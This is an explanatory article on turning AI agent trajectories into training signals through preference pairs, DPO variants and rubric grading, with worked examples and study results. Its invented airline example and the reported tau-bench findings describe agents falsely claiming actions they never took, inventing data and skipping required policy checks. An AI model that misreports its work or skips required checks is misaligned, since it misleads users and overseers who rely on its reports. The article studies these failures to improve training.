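# Preference pairs and rubric grading as training signals from AI agent trajectories

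## What a trajectory records and why it does not label itself

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It queries a database, runs a command or fills in a form, reads the result and chooses its next action, often dozens of times before it stops. Developers improve these models largely by training them on the agents' own attempts, and to do this they need to know which attempts, or which steps within an attempt, were better. Preference pairs and rubric grading are the two main ways to provide this information. A preference pair is two attempts, or two actions at the same point, with the better one labeled. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an attempt.

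### The record of one attempt

The full record of an attempt is its trajectory. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, gives a formal version. The agent receives a query $Q$. At each turn $t$ it writes a thinking trace $I_t$, takes an action $a_t$ (usually a tool call) and receives an observation $o_t$ from the environment. After $T$ such turns it writes one more thinking trace $I_T$ and a final answer $a_T$. If $z_t$ stands for the three items of turn $t$ taken together, the trajectory is

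$$(z_0,\ z_1,\ \dots,\ z_{T-1},\ I_T,\ a_T)$$

and the whole of it earns a single reward $R$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. One attempt sampled from the model is a rollout. Sampling involves chance, so several rollouts on the same task usually give different trajectories. The model under training goes by the name of policy, because training treats it as a rule that assigns probabilities to next actions.

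What an agent writes can differ from what it achieves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (its word for the trajectory) from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

An invented task shows how much can lie between the two. An airline agent must move a customer's booking to the next day if the fare rules allow it, then email a confirmation. When the agent stops, an automatic check looks up the date in the booking database and searches the log of outgoing mail. Suppose the policy produces these four rollouts:

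| Rollout | Fare rules | Booking | Email | Agent's last message | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read | Moved | Sent | True | Pass |
| B | Skipped (they happen to allow the change) | Moved | Sent | True | Pass |
| C | Read | Moved | Never sent | Claims the email went out | Fail |
| D | Read | Not moved: a tool error, then the same call five times over | Never sent | Admits that it gave up | Fail |

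### What a pass or fail leaves out

A score that depends only on how the attempt ended, like the last column here, is an outcome reward. It gives B the same score as A, although B would have moved the booking even if the fare rules had forbidden it. It also gives D, which reported its failure honestly, the same score as C, which lied.

Attempts like B are common in practice. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. They had GPT-5 read the transcripts for violations such as disallowed actions, false statements about the policy, invented data and claims of actions that never happened. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the attempts the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. Counting these attempts as failures lowered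 GPT-5's own success rate on the airline tasks from 0.60 to 0.44, and Mistral-Large-3's from 0.40 to 0.09. In the airline cases, GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had agreed to it and then never made the tool call, much as in rollout C.

The three researchers checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, so there were few false alarms. Because this check covered only flagged cases, it gives no estimate of how many violations the judge missed. Their count also gives a misquoted rule the same weight as a forbidden refund, and stronger models have since appeared. Even with these limits, the pass mark is still a poor description of how an agent worked.

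The check can also be wrong about the result itself. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it had found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better solution. Cao and colleagues found that attempts sometimes passed by accident because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, before the agent could carry it out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators have to read the logs for reasons like these. When they read the logs for τ-bench's airline tasks, they found that the benchmark had under-elicited the agents (drawn out less than they could do) by nearly 50%, measured by passing all five of five attempts.

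Longer trajectories make these problems worse. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A pass-or-fail result in that setup gives at most one bit of information about everything the agent did over about 64 turns. Another survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), describes the signal as growing sparser and noisier per step as tasks lengthen.

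### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps of a trajectory deserve credit or blame for its result. It is older than language models, but it is easy to see in the most common training method for agents, which barely addresses it.

The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. It is a form of reinforcement learning: the model makes attempts, receives rewards and shifts its probabilities towards whatever earned more. An older method, PPO, trains a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares each rollout with others on the same task. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

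$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, "mean" is the average reward of the group and "std" is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The update then makes every token of a rollout with a positive advantage more probable and every token of a rollout with a negative advantage less probable. Two brakes keep the changes small: a clip on how much a token's probability can profitably shift in one update, and a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model.

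In the airline group the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of +1, and C and D each get −1. All tokens that the policy wrote in a rollout share its number. Now take the single step of reading the fare rules. It occurs in A (+1), in C (−1) and in D (−1). If the three rollouts weigh about the same, the step ends up with a net push of −1, while B's decision to skip the rules gets +1. This update therefore teaches the policy to read the rules *less* often, and every one of the four outcome labels was correct. (With enough tasks where the rules forbid the change, B's shortcut would start to fail the check and the pressure would turn round. With few such tasks it might not.)

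According to *TRACE* (2026), GRPO with outcome rewards can favor a successful trajectory over failed ones, but inside any one trajectory it treats a tool call that helped the same as one that was wasted or did damage. In Zhang's example, one wrong call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

*VeriGate* (2026) points out that if all rollouts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes another bias: dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all rollouts get the same score. If only A had passed, its advantage would have been about +1.73 instead of +1. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes GRPO as a common foundation of agent training,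 and much recent work tries to refine its signal while keeping the method simple.

Sometimes the log doesn't contain enough information to work out how much credit an action deserves. Zhang proves this with a small example. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions according to a hidden fact that the log does not contain, the fact comes out each way half the time, and the agent always succeeds. The log shows both actions, each followed by success every time. That record fits a world in which the first action would always have worked and the second only when the hidden fact favoured it, but it fits the reverse equally well. The first action could therefore raise or lower the chance of success by 50 percentage points relative to the second, so even the sign of its credit is unknown. Determining the credit requires either restoring the same state and running both actions, which many environments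 do not allow exactly, or adding assumptions from outside the log.

The usual remedy for a thin outcome signal is a process reward, which scores how the agent carried out the attempt, either over the whole trajectory or step by step. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO that uses step scores. A scoring model rates each step, the ratings are normalised across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised ratings from its own step to the end. A bad late step therefore lowers the advantage of earlier steps only by its own normalised rating. *TRCA* (2026) lists the usual sources of process scores as large-scale human labelling of individual steps, or repeated rollouts and tree search to estimate how promising each intermediate point was. Both are expensive, which is much of the reason for looking at cheaper kinds of judgement.

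### Comparing attempts

In a relative judgement, a person or model reads two trajectories and picks the better one. This can distinguish attempts that the outcome check cannot. For example, the judge can prefer A to B because the agent in A read the rules, or D to C because the agent in D told the truth. The judge doesn't need to know how many points to deduct for a skipped rule.

The standard way to train on such choices is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier practice had two stages. Developers fitted a reward model to people's comparisons, on the assumption that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). They then used reinforcement learning to raise that reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference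 model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to the second stage. The best policy under that penalty takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Turn this round and the reward becomes a function of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison involves only differences in reward, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model at all. Its building block is the gap between the two models' log-probabilities for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

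$$\Delta(y)=\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss sets that gap for one answer of a pair against the gap for the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with trainable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, usually the policy before this stage. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. $\beta$ sets how strongly the method ties the policy to the reference. Each update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks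 in the wrong order.

The original experiments used single answers, in tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. For an agent, $y$ becomes everything the policy wrote during the trajectory, and the tool results serve as context. Suppose A is chosen and C is rejected. The two are identical through the booking change, so those steps contribute equally to both halves of the formula and cancel out. The whole update falls on the ending, where A sent the email and C falsely claimed to have sent it. If two trajectories diverge from the first turn, they have no shared steps to cancel, and the label again applies to everything at once.

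### Grading against criteria

The other kind of judgement is absolute. A grader decides whether a single trajectory meets each criterion in a rubric. For the airline task, one criterion might require the agent to read the fare rules before changing anything. B fails that criterion regardless of what the booking database contains.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as an explicitly structured set of natural-language criteria that are independent of one another and can each be verified separately and reproducibly. It distinguishes output-level rubrics, which assess the final response, from process-level rubrics, which assess intermediate steps and can catch flawed reasoning that led to a right answer. GRPO can use the weighted share of criteria met as the reward, in place of the 0 or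 1 from an ordinary outcome check, which is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion.

The two methods can be combined. Rubric scores can decide which of two attempts becomes the chosen one, and Anthropic lists both rubric scoring and pairwise comparison as methods for a model acting as grader. Neither method removes the difficulty in Zhang's proof. A developer may want the agent to "read the fare rules first" and make that a criterion, but the agent may meet it even when the step makes no difference to the result.

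### Where the two routes come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback introduced comparisons into language-model training. Rafailov and colleagues explain that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert one. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, established the two-stage method. Zhang puts the responses used at around 500 tokens. DPO followed in 2023 and removed the separate reward model.

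Teachers had long used rubrics to make grading consistent. According to Chen and colleagues, rubrics came to language models through evaluation. Up to 2023, most assessments of language models gave one overall judgement. Projects such as G-Eval then began to break quality into explicit dimensions that a model could score. A later and much more detailed example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Rafailov and colleagues note that some developers had also used rubrics early on to produce preference labels, by giving a language model a short written rubric and having it do the labelling.

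In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics, which had been an evaluation tool, as the training reward. A language model wrote the rubric for each question. They presented this as a middle ground between pass-or-fail checks, which don't suit many tasks, and preference rankings, which tend to reward surface features such as length. Their best variant scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure is weaker evidence because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded the finished models. All of the tasks asked for a single written answer in medicine or science, and none involved tool calls, error messages or checking whether an action, such as sending an email, had actually happened.

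## Building preference pairs from whole trajectories

To build preference pairs, a developer samples several trajectories from the agent on each task, scores them, and matches a better one with a worse one. The developer then discards unsuitable pairs and trains the policy on the rest, usually with DPO. The improved policy can generate trajectories for another round. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), a paper on training command-line agents, uses a simple version of this procedure. A program scores each trajectory, and a higher-scoring one becomes the chosen example while a lower-scoring one from the same environment becomes the rejected example.

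What the policy learns from such data depends heavily on where the chosen trajectory comes from and which pairs the developer throws out.

### Sources of the chosen trajectory

In early work, the chosen trajectory usually came from an expert. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO) in *Trial and Error*. They first trained a base agent by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of every action in a set of demonstrations, here the experts' trajectories. The agent then tried each training task once, and they paired its attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task. The trajectory with the higher reward became the chosen one, and if both succeeded, they discarded the pair. After DPO on these pairs, the improved agent could retry the tasks and produce new failures. They ran two such rounds on two of their benchmarks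 and one on the third.

The benchmarks were WebShop (a simulated online shop), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The table gives average rewards out of 100 for agents built on Llama-2-7B-Chat. "Unseen" marks task variations that were absent from training. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds the agent's own successful trajectories to the expert trajectories and continues training the agent by imitation.

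| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO (pairs and DPO) | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The second row is the most useful comparison, because that agent also learned from its own attempts but only from the successful ones. ETO beat it by 2 to 11 points, which suggests that the failures contained information missing from the successes. The PPO result probably reflects how hard that method was to run in 2024 more than how well reinforcement learning works for agents today. The tasks were also short by current standards, with expert trajectories averaging between 5 and 14 turns.

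*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) collected attempts with Monte Carlo tree search instead of sampling each one from start to finish. The web agent proposed several actions at each page. The search followed promising branches, also tried less-explored ones, and used the result of each finished attempt to update the scores of the actions that led to it. A language model also rated the proposed actions, because a single success or failure at the end gave the search too little guidance. The preference pairs compared branches at the same point in the tree, a design the next section covers. After one day of data collection, a Llama-3 70B agent's success rate at booking restaurant tables on a real website rose from 18.6% to 81.7%. It reached 95.4% when the agent could also search while it worked.

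Those figures are for search, self-critique and DPO together on one booking site, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed. The search also has to undo actions to try others, which real websites don't always allow. Putta and colleagues warn about letting an agent explore this way where it could transfer money or share private information.

An expert's trajectory is available even for tasks that the agent never solves, so it can show the agent something new. But it also differs from the agent's attempts in wording, length and habits that have nothing to do with success, and DPO has no way of separating these differences from the ones that matter. Taking both trajectories from the same model removes much of this problem. The price is that a task yields a pair only if the model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$,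 the chance that $n$ rollouts include at least one success and one failure is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

With four rollouts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 88% for a task the model solves half the time, but only 19% for a task it solves one time in twenty. Sixteen rollouts would raise the second figure to 56%. Pairs made from the model's own successes therefore come mostly from tasks of medium difficulty.

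*MiroThinker* (2025) is a more recent example. MiroMind built an open research agent that can make up to 600 tool calls on one question, and trained it with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. For DPO, the team generated preference data with the SFT model and labelled trajectories by whether the final answer was correct. They avoided rules about plan length, number of steps or reasoning structure because they had found that such rules introduced systematic biases and did not carry over between tasks.

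The team still filtered trajectories for quality. A chosen trajectory had to be coherent, include an explicit planning process, which was the one structural rule they kept, and end with a clear, correct answer. A rejected trajectory also had to reach a valid final answer, and the team removed trajectories with repetition, truncation or broken formatting. Because both trajectories in every pair finish, the pairs can only teach the policy to prefer the one that finished correctly.

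MiroMind also added a supervised term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{(+)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{(+)}$ is the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen trajectory and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The team says it added this term for stability and consistent behaviour. A more specific reason may be that the term discourages the chosen trajectory from becoming less probable. The DPO loss can fall even when this happens, provided that the rejected trajectory loses probability faster, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' gaps.

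The largest version of the agent, with 72 billion parameters, scored 81.9% on the text-only part of GAIA, a benchmark for agents that research questions with tools. *MiroThinker* gives no separate result for the DPO stage, so DPO's contribution is unknown. It reports that the 30-billion-parameter model scored an average of 8 to 10 points higher after reinforcement learning than after SFT, and credits reinforcement learning with the gain. But the DPO stage came between the two, so some of the gain may be due to DPO.

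### FinTrace and the pairs it throws away

In *FinTrace*, where agents answer financial questions by calling data tools, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) took the chosen trajectories from stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They split these reference trajectories into two parts and trained Qwen3 models on the first by SFT. The trained models then attempted the questions in the second part, with live tools and at most seven turns.

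Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each rollout with the reference for the same question, judging correctness, tool use, completeness and coherence. Cao, Li and colleagues randomised the order of the two because graders can favour whichever answer they read first. They let the grader declare a tie and kept a pair only if the reference won.

| Model and stage | Tool selection (F1, 0–1) | Answer quality (1–5) | Attempts with no final answer |
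|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 0.58 | 2.52 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT then DPO | 0.56 | 2.35 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, SFT | 0.60 | 1.93 | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, SFT then DPO | 0.64 | 2.71 | 5.8% |

(F1 combines how many of the right tools the agent called with how many of its calls were to the right tools.)

DPO made the smaller model slightly worse and the larger one much better. Most of the larger model's improvement seems to come from finishing more often. After SFT it failed to answer 44% of the time, and its unfinished attempts were available as rejected trajectories. MiroMind's filter would have removed them. A developer whose agent often stops early needs unfinished attempts among the rejected trajectories, but an agent that already finishes reliably would learn little from them because the pairs would be too easy.

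Cao, Li and colleagues explain the smaller model's decline by its weaker tool selection. DPO raised its average from 5.8 to 7.0 tool calls per question, many calls returned unhelpful data, and the model often ran out of room before it could answer. This is plausible, but the two SFT stages also used different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data, so size may not be the whole explanation. The grading is also a weak point because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both selected the training pairs and is FinTrace's standard judge. The researchers repeated their main benchmark with a judge from another company and got almost the same ranking, but they did this for 13 existing models and not for the ones they had trained.

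The filter discards every tie and every case in which the rollout beat the reference. Cao, Li and colleagues don't report how many rollouts this removed, but some were probably good. Experts reviewed the references for the benchmark's 800 test questions, but the training references mainly had to contain at least one successful tool call, so some may be poor. When the agent did better, a reversed pair, with the rollout as the chosen trajectory and the reference as the rejected one, could have taught it to keep its own solution and avoid the reference's mistake. Song and colleagues' rule allows such pairs because the trajectory with the higher reward is always the chosen one, whoever produced it.

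The argument for the filter is that it gives a clean signal. If a small model seems to beat a frontier model, the grader may well have made a mistake. But the filter has two costs:

- The reference is the chosen trajectory in every single pair. Any habit that distinguishes the frontier models from Qwen3, such as a fondness for tables, therefore predicts the label perfectly, and the policy can reduce its loss by copying the habit.
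- Mistakes survive in one direction only. If the grader wrongly prefers the rollout, the dataset loses a pair. If it wrongly prefers the reference, the dataset gains a pair with its label the wrong way round (a later section follows what such a pair does in training).

Random order stops a preference for the first answer from favouring references overall, but the preference can still cause these mistakes in individual comparisons. Running each comparison in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts would catch many of them, but would require twice as many runs.

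### What DPO does with a long pair

Once a pair is in the dataset, DPO applies its label to everything the agent wrote. The gradient of the loss for one pair, which gives the direction of the update, makes this visible:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta k\Big[\sum_j z^w_j\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_{w,j})-\sum_j z^l_j\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_{l,j})\Big]$$

$$k=\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_l)-\Delta(y_w)]\big)$$

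Here $y_{w,j}$ is token $j$ of the chosen trajectory, $y_{l,j}$ is token $j$ of the rejected one, and each probability is conditional on everything before it. The mask $z$ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for text that a tool returned, because training should not teach the agent to predict tool output. Song and colleagues and the FinTrace team both leave tool output out of the sum this way. The factor $k$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order.

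The whole pair has a single $k$, so every action in the chosen trajectory gets the same upward push, including detours and mistakes that happened not to matter, and every action in the rejected trajectory gets the same downward push. The push also applies to the agent's reasoning. Putta and colleagues, for example, counted the agent's plan, thoughts and explanations as part of its actions, along with the command it sent to the browser. Only the steps the two trajectories share before they diverge are exempt.

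In the airline example, rollouts A and B passed the outcome check and C and D failed it, so outcome-based pairing can produce four pairs. Suppose that every rollout that reads the fare rules does so as its first step, and that the step is worded identically each time.

| Chosen | Rejected | Effect on reading the fare rules | Effect on the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | None: both read them | More real emails, fewer false claims |
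| A | D | None: both read them | More completed bookings, fewer repeated calls, fewer honest admissions of failure |
| B | C | Less likely | More real emails, fewer false claims |
| B | D | Less likely | More completed bookings, fewer repeated calls, fewer honest admissions of failure |

Preferring B over C is correct by the outcome check, and training on this pair teaches the agent to send the email instead of pretending to. But the agent read the rules in C and not in B, so the same update also makes it more likely to skip them. None of the four pairs counteracts this effect. Preferring A over B would, but outcome scoring can't produce that pair because both attempts passed. To get it, a developer needs a judgement of how the agent worked, for instance from rubric scores.

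Length creates another problem, because the log-probability of a trajectory is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the chosen trajectory's probability stays fixed, the rejected trajectory has 4,000 tokens, and training makes each of those tokens about 1% less probable. The difference between the two gaps is then about 40. With $\beta=0.1$, a value that Song and colleagues used, the probability that DPO assigns to the correct ordering is $\sigma(4)$, or 98%, so almost no loss remains. For a rejected trajectory of 400 tokens, the same change gives $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%. Training can therefore remove most of the loss on a long pair by making features typical of long attempts slightly less probable, before the policy has learned much about the decision that went wrong.

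### Why many turns complicate the derivation

In DPO's derivation, the prompt-dependent partition function $Z$ cancels. Song and colleagues applied the derivation to agents by treating a whole trajectory as one long answer to the task instruction $u$. Both trajectories in a preference pair share $u$, so $Z(u)$ cancels even if their lengths differ.

But the derivation then assumes that the best policy can shift probability freely from bad trajectories to good ones. An agent controls its actions but not its tools' replies. If the booking system fails at random, nothing the agent writes can make it more likely to work. *LiteCoder-Terminal* raises the related objection that standard DPO treats the sequence as a single-step bandit problem (one choice followed by one reward) and ignores how the environment changes between steps.

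The alternative is to derive the loss turn by turn. The usual derivation then has a separate $Z$ for each state, where a state is everything that has happened up to that turn. Two trajectories that diverge pass through different states, so their $Z$ terms don't cancel. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) proposes a loss, DMPO, that keeps the policy's state-action occupancy measure close to the reference model's, rather than its action probabilities as in DPO. This measure is roughly how often the policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there, with each later turn discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$. The change leaves one $Z$ for all states, but it still enters once per turn, so it doesn't cancel when one trajectory has more turns than the other. To fix this, DMPO also normalises each trajectory by its length.

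In the resulting loss, each turn's log-probability gap gets a weight. For turn $t$ of a trajectory with $T$ turns, the weight is

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\gamma^{t-1}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t+1})}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

The first turn always has weight 1, and later turns have less. With $\gamma=0.9$ and ten turns, the last turn's weight is about 0.06. Trajectory length also matters less than in plain DPO. A 40-turn trajectory has about twice the total weight of a 10-turn one, while in plain DPO it would have four times the weight if the turns were equally long.

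Whether this weighting helps depends on where the important decisions are. In the pair B over C, it would give full weight to B's decision to skip the rules and much less to the email at the end, which would strengthen the harmful lesson relative to the useful one. It should work better in tasks where an early mistake ruins the whole attempt.

*SDPO* (2025), a paper on agents for social conversation, also disputes DMPO's mathematics, arguing that it counts the discount twice and normalises by length without a rigorous proof. *SDPO* instead cuts segments with equal numbers of turns from the two conversations, so that $Z$ cancels exactly. Developers have not settled on one method. *LiteCoder-Terminal* uses DMPO, while MiroThinker and FinTrace use DPO on the whole trajectory, and FinTrace's larger model improved a great deal with DPO.

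### Hard negatives and Plan-RewardBench

A pair teaches little if the rejected trajectory is obviously bad. If rejected trajectories are always longer or messier, the policy or reward model can learn to recognise length or messiness instead of quality. Developers therefore look for hard negatives, which are rejected trajectories that look nearly as good as the chosen ones. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how to make them and introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs built this way for testing graders. The paper also offers the method as a blueprint for making training data.

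The pairs cover four kinds of situation: planning with several tools, recovering from tool errors, requests for which no suitable tool exists, and requests the agent should refuse. Of the trajectories, 70% are natural rollouts from several models under different prompts and settings. Another 22% are perturbations, in which a model makes a small edit to the agent's text in a high-scoring trajectory but leaves the recorded tool calls and results unchanged. For example, the edit might make the agent follow a constraint the user has since changed. The remaining 8% come from rule-based injections, which insert a specific fault such as a dropped budget limit, a swapped name or a failed call that the agent repeats unchanged.

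To label the pairs, Wang and colleagues had three model graders score every trajectory from 1 to 5 against a rubric for its situation, then took the median. A second review followed if the scores differed by two points or more, if the graders disagreed about a critical fault, or if candidates tied. Wang and colleagues dropped cases that remained unclear. The dataset includes both near pairs, with a score gap of 1, and wide pairs, with a gap of 2 or more. Finally, a grader compared the two trajectories in each pair directly, and only pairs where its preference matched the scores were kept. The published list of models includes only two for all this grading, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the three graders' scores were probably not all independent.

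The control for length worked well in most of the dataset. In the hard multi-turn planning pairs, for instance, chosen inputs average 6,523 tokens and rejected ones 6,554. The refusal pairs are an exception. Their chosen inputs average 1,219 tokens and their rejected ones 2,233, so a grader that just picked the shorter trajectory might do well on them.

Two people also judged 291 of the pairs independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. This shows that people who follow the rubrics mostly reach the same answer. It doesn't show whether they agree with the labels, though Wang and colleagues take it as confirmation that the labels are reliable.

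They then tested 21 graders. The best was right on about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, for each type in three of the categories.

| Type of grader | Number tested | Overall average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model: scores each trajectory alone | 6 | 52.8–69.2 | 66.2 | 75.4 | 58.5 |
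| Generative reward model: trained to compare two | 3 | 65.0–66.5 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 62.4 |
| General language model: prompted to compare two | 12 | 50.7–70.0 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 84.8 |

No grader was best in every category. GPT-5 had the highest score on refusals, 84.8%, but got only 45.8% on hard multi-turn planning. That category has just 73 pairs, so the margin of error is about ±11 points and GPT-5's result is indistinguishable from guessing. Qwen-Plus, which had also generated some of the trajectories, had the highest overall score, but its lead over the best scalar model was less than one point, too small to mean much.

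The graders repeated certain mistakes. They often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly, and they gave credit for retrying a failed call without changing it. They also missed cases where an agent carried out the user's original request after the user had changed it. Training on pairs labelled by graders like these could teach an agent to make pointless calls.

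A grader that is right 70% of the time on difficult pairs can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had a Qwen3-32B agent make four attempts at each task in BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, and let different graders pick one. Random picks scored 49.3, Qwen-Plus's picks scored 55.1, and a perfect grader's would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus achieved nearly half of the possible improvement, but the experiment only tested choosing among finished attempts, not training on them.

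Accuracy fell sharply on the longest inputs, and beyond 32,000 tokens several graders did worse than chance. The general language models, which have to read both trajectories at once, fell furthest, while the scalar models declined more gradually. This drop must rest on few pairs, since the longest single input in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens and most are far shorter. When length is measured in turns, however, the graders that compare trajectories did better than the scalar ones, averaging 65.8% against 52.0% on trajectories of more than 30 turns. With so few long pairs, the benchmark provides little evidence about comparisons at the lengths agents now reach. Two trajectories from the software-engineering setup in Zhang's survey would total about 262,000 tokens, eight times the 32,000-token threshold.

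## Building preference pairs from single decisions

Pairing whole trajectories puts one label on everything the agent did after two attempts diverged, whether or not it mattered. Developers can avoid much of this problem by finding or creating a point where two attempts have the same history and comparing only the next decision in each.

### How a shared history cancels

Suppose two trajectories share a history $h$ (every message, action and tool result up to some point) and then continue differently, as $c_w$ in the better one and $c_l$ in the worse one. The log-probability of a sequence is a sum over its tokens, so each trajectory's gap between the policy and the reference model splits into two parts:

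$$\Delta(y_w)=\Delta(h)+\Delta(c_w\mid h),\qquad \Delta(y_l)=\Delta(h)+\Delta(c_l\mid h)$$

DPO uses only the difference between the gaps, so $\Delta(h)$ disappears:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(c_w\mid h)-\Delta(c_l\mid h)]\big)$$

The history now acts as a longer prompt, so the airline pair A over C trains only the ending. If the gap is 2.0 for the steps that A and C share, 0.5 for A's ending and −0.3 for C's ending, the whole trajectories have gaps of 2.5 and 1.7. The difference is 0.8, the same as for the endings alone. Training can still slightly change the agent's behavior on the shared steps, because all its actions depend on the same parameters.

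The cancellation requires identical text. If two separately sampled attempts take the same actions but word their reasoning differently, the label applies to the reasoning too. A developer can prevent this by putting one attempt's history in the prompt for both continuations.

Comparing single actions also avoids the problem that the partition function $Z$ causes in long tasks. Two actions taken from the same state have the same $Z$, so it cancels without any correction for length.

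### Matching recorded states

The cheapest source of such pairs is a log of past attempts. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, builds them for a web agent. A guardrail, meaning a program that checks each step, has already marked every logged action as a pass or a fail. The log also holds the page's address, a hash (a short fingerprint) of its contents and the goal of the task. The procedure is short:

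1. Group the logged steps that have the same address, hash and goal.
2. Within each group, separate the passing actions from the failing ones.
3. Pair every passing action with every failing one, using the page and the goal as the shared prompt.

In Verma's example, the goal specifies high priority. On the same page, one attempt set the priority field to "High" and another set it to "Low", so the pair isolates that choice. The method could also produce the missing airline pair, with A preferred over B, because a guardrail requiring the agent to read the fare rules first would pass A's opening action and fail B's.

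Verma reports no measured gain from these pairs. The chapter misreads *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) when it says that pairing whole trajectories lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. TGPO merges matching states from several attempts into a tree, scores the actions at each state, and gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in score. It reached 78.6% on a set of shopping tasks, against 72.1% for ordinary DPO, but the DPO baseline already used step-level labels from the same tree, so the 6.5-point difference doesn't measure the effect of pairing whole trajectories.

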